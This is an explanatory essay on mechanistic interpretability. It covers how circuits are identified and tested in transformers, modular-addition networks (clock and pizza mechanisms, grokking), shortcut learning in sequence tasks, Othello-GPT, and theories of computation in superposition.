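# Dedicated Circuits in Single-Task Networks and Shared Parts in Broadly Trained Language Models

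## What a circuit is and when its boundary means something

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Training adjusts the network's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the outputs are right. Because nobody writes the resulting program, researchers have to analyse the trained network to learn how it does something. They usually look for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts, with the connections between them, that is responsible for one behaviour. Identifying a circuit means drawing a boundary between those parts and the rest of the network.

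The best-understood circuits come from small networks trained from scratch on one narrow task, such as addition modulo a prime (arithmetic on a clock face with, say, 113 hours). A language model learns to predict the next word across a very wide range of text and must use the same weights for arithmetic, grammar, capital cities and computer code, so it is far from obvious that a boundary inside it marks off anything real.

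### The parts of a transformer

Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector. This vector is a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector, as it is updated through the model, the residual stream. Every part of the model reads from the stream and adds its result back. Nothing overwrites the stream, so the only way to erase something from it is to add its negative.

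Two kinds of part add to the stream. An attention head moves information from some token positions to others. For example, at the end of "The Colosseum is in", a head might bring in information from the position of "Colosseum". An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately, using hidden units called neurons that each respond to some pattern in the stream. Each layer of the model has a set of heads followed by one MLP block. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

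The heads within a layer work independently. If *x* is the stream on its way into an attention layer with 12 heads, the stream on its way out is

*x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*)

where each *h* is the output of one head. This is convenient for anyone who wants to take the model apart, since one can delete a single term and leave the others standing. It also means that any part can affect any later part directly, however many layers lie between them. The full wiring diagram connects nearly everything to everything after it, and a circuit is a sparse selection from that dense graph.

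### Removing parts and swapping them

One of the best-known circuits comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a group called the name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

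The simplest way to test whether a head matters is ablation, which means removing its contribution and measuring how the model's performance changes. Setting the head's output to zero is one option, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on the head's usual output as a roughly fixed offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, so they used the head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about who is who.

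Patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, the numbers each part outputs. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one part's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carried information about the landmark. Repeating this for every part of interest takes a great many runs on a large model, so big studies often use gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once.

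Ablating a part disturbs everything the part does, including general functions such as detecting that the text is in English, whereas patching disturbs only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds parts that process the person's identity, but misses any part that detects that the answer should be a country, because such a part behaves the same way on both. A circuit found by patching between near-identical prompts can therefore leave out general parts that the task needs. Ablation will find many of these general parts, whatever the task.

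### Why breadth makes the boundary harder to draw

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a small transformer trained only to do modular addition. It first memorised answers, then developed a general method alongside them. Finally, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorising parts. Nearly everything useful that remained served addition. The circuit's boundary is easy to draw in such a network because there is hardly anything outside the circuit to exclude. A mistake in drawing it also does little harm, because a misplaced part does not belong to some other behaviour.

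In a broadly trained model, a circuit's boundary must separate one behaviour from thousands of others that use the same weights. A house's mains cable is necessary for the kettle to work, but nobody would call it the kettle's own circuit, because cutting it also stops the fridge. A single-task network has no other behaviour to check in this way, so even reverse-engineering it completely cannot show researchers whether they could have picked its computation out from among others.

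### Four tests of a boundary

A circuit passes the test of necessity if removing it destroys the behaviour. Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, though, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the circuit with a random set of other parts, equal in number and of the same kinds:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

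If a model scores 90% intact, 70% without the random set and 25% without the circuit, its necessity is 45/90, or 0.5.

A low score does not show that a part is idle. GPT-2 small has backup name movers, heads that normally don't copy the name but start to when the regular name movers are removed. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how this distorts scores. Their score was how much patching reduced the gap between the right and wrong names' logits. The regular name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74, which made the backups look more important. When heads further downstream were held at their normal values to stop them from compensating, the regular name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

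A circuit is sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour alone. Many papers call this faithfulness. To test it, researchers keep the circuit running normally, replace all activations outside it with averages or with activations from another prompt, and check whether the model still gives the right answer. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), circuits often include less than 5% of a model's connections, so the test corrupts most of the model.

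Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy case in which part C takes input from parts A and B. If C fires only when both A and B do, each of them is necessary but neither is sufficient. If either one is enough to make C fire, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, which is roughly the situation with backup heads.

Sufficiency can also come in degrees. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 heads acting alone keeps about 60% of the model's margin on the task, while a larger set of 189 heads does better than the intact model. A circuit can outperform the full model if the heads outside it make the right answer less likely, as some heads in GPT-2 small do on the Mary-and-John sentences. The boundary is still unclear, since either the 79 heads or the 189 could count as the circuit.

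Consistency is how much the same parts recur across examples of one task. Li and Subramani test it by extracting a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, keeping the parts that appear in at least half of them, and measuring what share of each example's circuit those parts cover. A low share means that the "circuit for addition" is an average over many different circuits, such as those for 47 + 63 and 12 + 9, and describes none of them well.

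Specificity is the degree to which removing a task's circuit harms that task more than other tasks. Without this test, or a requirement that circuits be small, the entire network would count as a circuit for addition. Removing the network makes addition fail, keeping it preserves addition, and the same parts recur in every example.

Circuits found in trained models can fall short of the definition even on their own task. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) ran three strict statistical tests on six published circuits. The tests checked whether the circuit performs as well as the model, whether the rest of the model retains anything relevant to the task, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections. The two synthetic circuits, which programmers had hard-coded into the model, passed all three tests. Of the four from trained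 transformers, one passed two tests, one passed a single test, and two, including the Mary-and-John circuit, passed none. All four were still far from random selections of parts, so they do capture some real structure, but their boundaries are less clean than the definition suggests.

### What the boundary encloses

The conclusion can also depend on the units that make up the circuit. Many studies build circuits from components, meaning attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The five models in Li and Subramani's main comparison, with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights each, have between 234 and 1,188 components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A boundary around components is therefore coarse, because including a single MLP block means including thousands of neurons, regardless of what those neurons do.

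Neurons can be a poor choice of finer unit because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The information may lie in a subspace, a set of directions in the space of activations, that does not line up with individual neurons. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that analysing single neurons will not be illuminating in that case. The residual stream has no special axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate it, adjust the matrices that read from and write to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Each head works in a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) treats subspaces as something like program variables that particular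 heads read and write.

Some researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and build circuits from those features. The smallest unit is a single weight, the number on one connection. Researchers can mask individual weights to see which ones a behaviour depends on, but the circuit diagram then has a vast number of candidate entries.

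Two tasks may use the same head but different subspaces of its output. Their circuits then overlap at that head if one counts components but not if one counts subspaces, so a claim about whether two circuits overlap should say which unit it counts.

### Why two circuits overlap

Circuits for different tasks can have parts in common for three quite different reasons.

A model may use the same operation for both tasks. A head that copies an earlier word to the output would help it name the recipient of a drink and answer a question about a passage, so learning a separate copying operation for each task would add little.

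A part may also appear in a circuit because every task needs it. Some early MLP blocks plausibly turn raw tokens into a form that later parts can use. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed well on the Mary-and-John sentences when they knocked out any single MLP block other than the first. If the first block does general preparatory work, it will appear in the circuit for any task, so finding it there reveals little about how the model does a particular one.

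The remaining possibility is that the model has packed separate computations into the same part. Superposition means that a network stores more features or computations than it has dimensions or neurons, so they share units and interfere somewhat with each other. Transformers are under pressure to do this. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Two tasks can therefore share a head or a neuron even if they are unrelated.

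An overlap score is the same in all three cases. Li and Subramani object that earlier studies took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether every other task needed those components too. Further experiments can help distinguish these cases. If every task needs the part, removing it should damage a third, unrelated task. If the model has packed two computations into one part, analyzing finer units should separate them at least partly. If both tasks reuse one operation, patching an activation from one task into the other should have a predictable effect. Of the three results, this one seems the least likely to occur by accident.

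### Overlap and specificity in numbers

Suppose a model has 200 heads, and researchers find two circuits of 20 heads each, with 10 heads in both. Each circuit has 50% of its heads in common with the other. A more usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two circuits cover 20 + 20 − 10 = 30 different heads, so J = 10/30, or 0.33. The same 10 shared heads can be reported as half of each circuit or as a third of the heads in the two circuits combined.

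Whether an overlap of 0.33 is high depends on how much overlap chance would produce. If each circuit is a random fraction *p* of the parts, a given part is in both circuits with probability *p*² and in at least one with probability 2*p* − *p*², so the expected overlap is about *p*/(2 − *p*). Here *p* is 0.1, so chance gives about 0.05, and 0.33 is more than six times that. If each circuit held half the model, chance alone would give 0.33. The chance level can differ by kind of part. If the model also has 20 MLP blocks and every circuit includes 15 of them, random choice would give an overlap of 0.6 among the blocks. A study that lumped heads and blocks together could mistake that chance overlap for meaningful sharing.

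Showing that a circuit is specific to one task requires ablations. The invented figures below show how many percentage points accuracy falls on each of three tasks when each task's circuit is removed.

| Task tested | Without the addition circuit | Without the names circuit | Without the verb-agreement circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Names | 50 | 55 | 40 |
| Verb agreement | 40 | 30 | 35 |

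Li and Subramani summarise such a table with the specificity gap, the harm to a task from removing its own circuit minus the mean harm to it from removing other tasks' circuits. Write Δ(A, B) for the fall on task A without task B's circuit:

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − mean of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B

For addition this is 60 − (20 + 10)/2 = 45 points. For names it is 55 − 45 = 10, and for verb agreement it is 35 − 35 = 0. Removing the agreement circuit damages agreement considerably, perhaps enough to pass a test of necessity, but removing another task's circuit damages it just as much on average.

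The gap compares effects within a row of the table. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a related measure, called net, that compares effects within a column. It is the harm that removing a circuit does to its own task, minus the mean harm the same removal does to the other tasks. (They also rescale and cap the effects, which doesn't matter here.) For the addition column, net is 60 − (50 + 40)/2 = 15, far below the gap of 45 for the addition row. Addition depends heavily on parts that the other two circuits mostly lack, but removing those parts harms the other tasks nearly as much. The gap is therefore a starting point for judging whether addition has its own machinery, while net is more relevant to whether addition can be switched off without harming the rest of the model.

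## Networks trained on a single task

Most of the networks that shaped the idea of a circuit have only one task, so neither the specificity gap nor net applies to them. But these networks are small enough for researchers to check on every possible input.

The standard example is modular addition, in which a network is given *a* and *b* and outputs the remainder of *a* + *b* on division by a fixed number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this modulo 113. The network has four attention heads and one MLP block of 512 neurons. It reads two numbers followed by an equals sign, and outputs its answer at the equals sign. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs and tested it on the rest.

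### Addition as rotation

The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed evenly around a circle. Adding *b* to *a* then means starting at *a*'s angle and turning by *b*'s angle, and sums of 113 or more wrap around automatically. The trained network does a version of this in three steps.

The embedding turns the input numbers *a* and *b* into vectors that provide cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). These sines and cosines are called Fourier features. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, where the whole number *k* is the frequency, or how many times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle. The network uses several frequencies at once.

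The attention heads and the MLP block then combine the two inputs, using the school identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

This is the hard step, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The last step is easier. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights already contain cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) as fixed numbers, so a weighted sum is enough to get

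cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here exactly when *c* is the right answer. The final score for *c* is a weighted sum of these cosines, one for each frequency.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each unit adds 360/7 = 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The first identity gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives a sine of 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. With equal weight on two frequencies, the scores of all seven candidates are as follows.

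| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-highest answers. The second frequency gives its next-highest scores to different answers, so adding the two scores increases the lead to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency would separate the right answer from its neighbours on the circle by less than 0.002, so the network needs several frequencies.

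### The evidence for five frequencies

The network learned this method during training. Nanda and colleagues inferred it from the trained weights and then tested it. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, and found that the embedding uses only 6 of the 56 distinct frequencies available. The later parts of the network make significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

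The weights from the neurons to the answer scores reduce almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) explains between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. A sum of five cosines, each with one fitted coefficient, explains 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million output scores.

The evidence so far is suggestive but only correlational. The causal evidence comes from altering the network and measuring its loss, which is low when the network puts high probability on the right answers. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73.

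| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

The ten directions are clearly both necessary and sufficient for the task. Removing them makes the network do worse than guessing, and keeping only them makes it do slightly better than the intact network, presumably because everything else adds a little noise.

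Describing the circuit in terms of whole components would be nearly useless, because the network has only five and uses them all. Two of the heads compute products at particular frequencies, and the other two mainly amplify the embeddings. It is more informative to describe the circuit in terms of directions in the space of neuron activity. Individual neurons match these directions fairly well. For 433 neurons, a formula in a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. Frequency 14, for example, has 44 neurons of its own.

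### Why the boundary is easy to draw

This network only ever adds pairs of numbers, so its weights do almost nothing else. For part of training, though, they held two mechanisms for that one task. The network memorised its training examples in about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). The rotation mechanism formed between then and epoch 9,400, so at epoch 5,000 it shared the weights with the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed low throughout this period. It rose sharply only during the cleanup that followed, up to about epoch 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Researchers call this late rise grokking.

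A network can contain working structure that does not show in its behaviour. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines networks without attention, including some trained on so many wrong labels that they could not generalise. The input weights of these networks still followed near-square waves with the right relationship between the two inputs and the output. The researchers extracted the wave positions from networks with 0.40% accuracy and used them to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8%.

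### How the neurons multiply

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that the products appear in the neurons' activity, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they did not explain how the MLP block produces them. The block's neurons use ReLU, a function that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, so it is not obvious how they could compute products.

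*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of a simpler network, with 512 neurons, no attention and a modulus of 23. Each neuron learns one frequency *w* and one phase φ, a starting angle on the circle, so its input is cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ). Most of the paper's theory assumes that the neuron squares this input. Expanding the square gives several terms, including cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2φ). The neuron's output weight for candidate *c* is proportional to cos(*wc* + 2φ), with exactly twice the input phase. Multiplying these two cosines gives ½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which does not depend on φ, plus a term that does.

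A single neuron is therefore noisy. But the neurons at each frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so the terms that depend on φ cancel when the network adds the neurons' outputs. He and colleagues describe this as majority voting. Even in the ideal case, the sum also has peaks at *c* = 2*a* and *c* = 2*b*, but they are half as high as the peak at the correct answer, so the network still chooses correctly.

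They also proved how a neuron gets its frequency. All the frequencies are present in the neuron's random starting weights, and the one with the largest initial size and the best-aligned phases grows fastest during training and dominates. A different random start will therefore give the same neuron a different frequency. No single neuron should matter much, since there are 512 neurons for 11 frequencies. The mechanism is about as well understood as anything inside a neural network, but which neurons carry it depends partly on chance.

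### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same task may learn different mechanisms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention and appeared to use the rotation method, which they call the clock. Model A had constant attention, so it could not use attention to multiply its inputs. It also reached perfect accuracy, apparently by a different method.

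That route, the pizza, starts from the same circle but averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. The average is a point inside the circle. For 5 and 4 modulo 7, it lies on a line through the centre at 231.4 degrees. The averages for 6 + 3, 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 all lie on that same line, some of them on the other side of the centre, and all of these sums equal 2. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the point is on, as if it were picking out a pair of opposite pizza slices. The resulting score is

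|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor is the distance of the point from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The distance depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle. It is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other and their average falls close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by isolating single circles in Model A. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the model's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. Model A also responded almost identically to small changes in either input (a similarity of 99%), as the pizza method requires, whereas in Model B the similarity was 33%. Model A needs several circles because it is weak on pairs of inputs that are opposite on a circle, and pairs that are opposite on one circle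 need not be opposite on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The embedding held three further circles that look like part of the mechanism but got only 16.7% of sums right by themselves. They may be left over from earlier in training.

Zhong and colleagues then gradually varied the strength of attention between the two models. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Some networks may be hybrids, in which different circles work in different ways. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular embeddings, and among networks with two to four layers the share was around 10%. In others the numbers lay along lines or twisted three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

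### One algorithm behind the variety

Two papers from 2025 argue that much of this variety is superficial. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one split a calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. For example, if an answer modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

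A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors, so the theorem does not apply exactly. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version instead. A neuron tuned to one frequency responds to a run of answers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and combining several frequencies leaves a single candidate. In the table for 5 + 4, for example, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 gets a positive score from both.

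They prove that random frequencies can clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones even if the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In networks trained on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies followed that curve closely. The theory also assumes that neurons compute simple waves, and this held for the first layer of every architecture they tried, including clocks and pizzas. In networks without attention, replacing every neuron with such waves left accuracy at 100%. Later transformer layers needed a more complicated formula.

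Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. They downloaded one of the clock networks that Zhong and colleagues published and found that the inputs to its neurons formed a flat disc, as the pizza method predicts, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variance. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two architectures were almost indistinguishable on the paper's measures.

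This is strong evidence that clock and pizza networks are closely related. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain, but they now look like differences of degree. Whether the networks share "one mechanism" depends on how abstract a description one accepts. The shared algorithm works with any suitable handful of frequencies, so two networks can both follow it without having any frequency in common. Knowing the algorithm lets a researcher predict what kind of circuit the next network will contain, but not which neurons or directions make up that circuit. McCracken and colleagues also leave some basic facts unexplained, including how many neurons each frequency needs.

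### Shortcuts in number sequences

A sequence task makes it easier to see how a network can get the right answers by an unintended method. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers to continue sequences modulo 127 in which a fixed rule generates each number from the previous ones. An order-2 rule uses the last two numbers and an order-3 rule uses the last three. One order-3 rule is

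*q*ₜ = *q*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₂ + *q*ₜ₋₃

The same rule one step earlier says that *q*ₜ₋₂ + *q*ₜ₋₃ equals *q*ₜ₋₁ − *q*ₜ₋₄. Substituting this gives a shortcut:

*q*ₜ = 2*q*ₜ₋₁ − *q*ₜ₋₄

The shortcut uses two numbers instead of three, but it reaches one step further back, so it cannot predict the fourth number. Chen and colleagues call this a delay of 1. On valid sequences the two formulas agree from the fifth number on, so test accuracy there doesn't show which one a network uses. The researchers therefore fed the networks random numbers that follow no rule and checked which formula matched the predictions.

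In the reported examples, networks readily learned shortcuts with a delay of 1 or 3 and struggled to learn the original rule. With delays of 5 or 7, they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later. With delays of 9 or 13, they learned the original rule without first learning the shortcut. What they learned also depended on the training objective. Making the first prediction count 40 times as much suppressed even the shortcut with a delay of 1. Some networks used the original rule for early positions in a sequence and a shortcut for later ones. "The circuit for this rule" would then be an average over two computations, the kind of failure the consistency test is meant to catch.

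Hiding some of the numbers during training had a similar effect. Under the order-2 rule *q*ₜ = *q*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₂, a network can still compute *q*₉ as 2*q*₇ + *q*₆ when *q*₈ is hidden. Chen and colleagues recovered several such formulas from a single network, each for a different pattern of hidden numbers.

They also trained networks on two order-2 rules, with a tag before each number indicating which rule came next. Four networks trained without gaps applied the tagged rule to the last two numbers every time, even when the researchers replaced all the values with random ones. Of four networks trained with 10% of the numbers hidden, two did the same. The other two matched the simple addition rule in only 29% and 59% of cases, though they still followed the other rule perfectly. Training with gaps had therefore changed how these two networks computed even on the test inputs, which had no gaps.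 Four runs are too few to tell how common this is, but they show that identical training conditions can lead to different computations.

### Partial rules in an Othello network

Board games are harder for a network to solve compactly than modular addition. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer, on sequences of moves in the game Othello, with the single task of predicting legal next moves. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. For example, if the player has a disc on E1 and the opponent has one on F1, the player can place a disc on an empty G1.

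According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that many of the network's neurons follow explicit logical rules. Some neurons in the middle layers detect specific board patterns that make a particular move legal, and Lin and colleagues intervened on these neurons to confirm that they contribute to the prediction. The 2025 paper automates the search for such neurons by checking how well a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the board) can predict when each neuron is active.

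If the analysis by Lin and colleagues is right, a network trained on one narrow task can still solve it with many partial rules, each covering a few squares. Broad training would then not be the only cause of such solutions. The architecture may be partly responsible. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot replay a long game one move at a time, and many local checks in parallel may be the best it can do.

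### What changes under competition

The modular addition network shows that a full account of a trained network is possible. Researchers can write down its algorithm, replace most of its neurons with formulas, and destroy its performance by removing ten directions. Addition is a favourable case even within modular arithmetic. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other operations have no analytical algorithm. Nanda and colleagues were cautious about larger models, which they expected to use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

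The harder problem is that this network could devote 44 neurons to a single frequency because no other task needed them. If it also had to learn several other operations, or English grammar, those neurons would be useful for other tasks. Training might then represent the same rotation in directions spread across neurons, share parts of it with other tasks, or produce a less exact method that uses fewer resources. Language models do contain Fourier features for numbers, so the representation can survive broad training. But this doesn't show whether any set of neurons or directions in those models is dedicated to addition in the way that the 44 neurons are dedicated to frequency 14.

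## Theory of why tasks would share parts of a network

A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for 100 tasks if each task needs 10 neurons of its own. A modular addition network has only one task, but a language model might run out of room, which would be a reason for unrelated tasks to share neurons. Tasks might share attention heads even when there is enough room to separate them. Later parts of a model receive only the sum of what the heads in a layer write, so training may not favor keeping each task in its own head.

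### Computing more results than there are neurons

A space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network gives each feature one of these nearly perpendicular directions and reads the feature by measuring how far the activation vector extends in that direction. Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, other active features slightly alter the reading, an error called interference. According to *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the interference in one reading is about √(*k*/*D*) when *k* features are active in *D* dimensions. Ten active features in 1,000 dimensions would cause an error of about 0.1 on a signal of 1. Inactive features add nothing to that error, so a network can store many features with little interference as long as few are active together.

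Computing with the stored features is harder. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a layer in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that must compute, for every pair among *m* yes-or-no features, whether both are on. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) is 1 if *x* and *y* are both 1, and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this method needs 499,500 neurons.

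The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so the neuron stays at zero unless at least two of its features are on. Averaging all the neurons that read both feature 3 and feature 8 shows whether both are on. Some of these neurons may fire because another pair is on, such as features 3 and 17. But few of the neurons that read 3 and 8 also read 17, so the average stays close to zero. The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of *m*, or roughly as √*m* if the inputs are in superposition.

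In a deep network, the errors would build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers to correct them. They prove that a network of width *D* can then imitate a logic circuit about *D*^1.5 gates wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains the answers for all pairs, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A researcher may therefore be able to read a quantity from a model's activations even if the model never uses it.

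### Packing whole circuits into one network

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended this from logic gates to small networks that perform any task. They concluded that the number of weights, rather than the number of neurons, limits how many tasks a network can hold. If there are *T* small networks with *n* weights each, and only *k* of them run at once, a large network needs about *kTn* weights to hold them all. Their calculation of how errors spread through several layers was wrong, but a sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrects it with a modified construction.

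In the sequel, each small circuit has *d* neurons per layer and the large network has *D*. The construction divides each layer of the large network into *d* groups. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second, and so on. Neurons from the same circuit tend to be active together, and this grouping ensures that they never share a network neuron.

Each circuit neuron is copied onto *S* different network neurons in its group, and its value is the average of the copies. Any two circuits can share at most one network neuron per group. The large network's weights are the sum of all the circuits' weights, each spread over the relevant copies. With *D* = 1,000, *d* = 10 and *S* = 6, there are ten groups of 100 neurons, and each circuit occupies 60.

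### Where the noise comes from

Suppose circuit A is active, circuit B is inactive, and they share one of B's six copies of a neuron. A's signal then appears in B's average at a sixth of its strength, although that average should be zero. The typical error in an inactive circuit is √(*zd*/*D*), where *z* is the number of active circuits. For *D* = 1,000, *d* = 10 and *z* = 1, this is 0.1.

The next layer makes things worse, because B's weights remain in the network when B is inactive. They process the stray signal and pass the result to neurons that A uses. The contribution from B alone is tiny, but every other inactive circuit that picked up a stray signal does the same. From the second layer on, the typical error in an active circuit at layer *l* is therefore

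√((*l* − 1) *zTd*²/*D*²)

Without noise suppression, the error would multiply by roughly √(*Td*/*D*) at every layer and the construction would fail. The construction suppresses noise using the flat part of the ReLU function, where the output is zero. Small disturbances must not affect a circuit while it is inactive, so neurons that only inactive circuits use stay at zero and pass nothing on. Noise can then travel only through the few neurons that active circuits use.

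Noise can be avoided in some cases. In *Ping pong computation in superposition*, Gibson designed a network that has no error when exactly one circuit is active at a time.

### The bound for a layer of 1,000 neurons

*Circuits in Superposition 2* gives an approximate upper bound on the number of circuits if the error must stay small in every circuit on every input:

*T*max = Õ((1/*z*²)(*D*²/*d*²))

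Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. *D*² is the number of weights between two layers of the large network, and *d*² is the number between two layers of a circuit. With one circuit active, the circuits can therefore have about as many weights in total as the network that holds them. For *D* = 1,000 and *d* = 10, the formula gives these numbers.

| Circuits active at once | Dedicated neurons | Superposition, ignoring constants and logarithms |
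|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 100 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

The advantage disappears once ten circuits are active together, whereas with dedicated neurons all 100 tasks could run at once. Doubling the width would quadruple the numbers in the last column. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with width, so storage capacity is a poor guide to how much the layer can compute.

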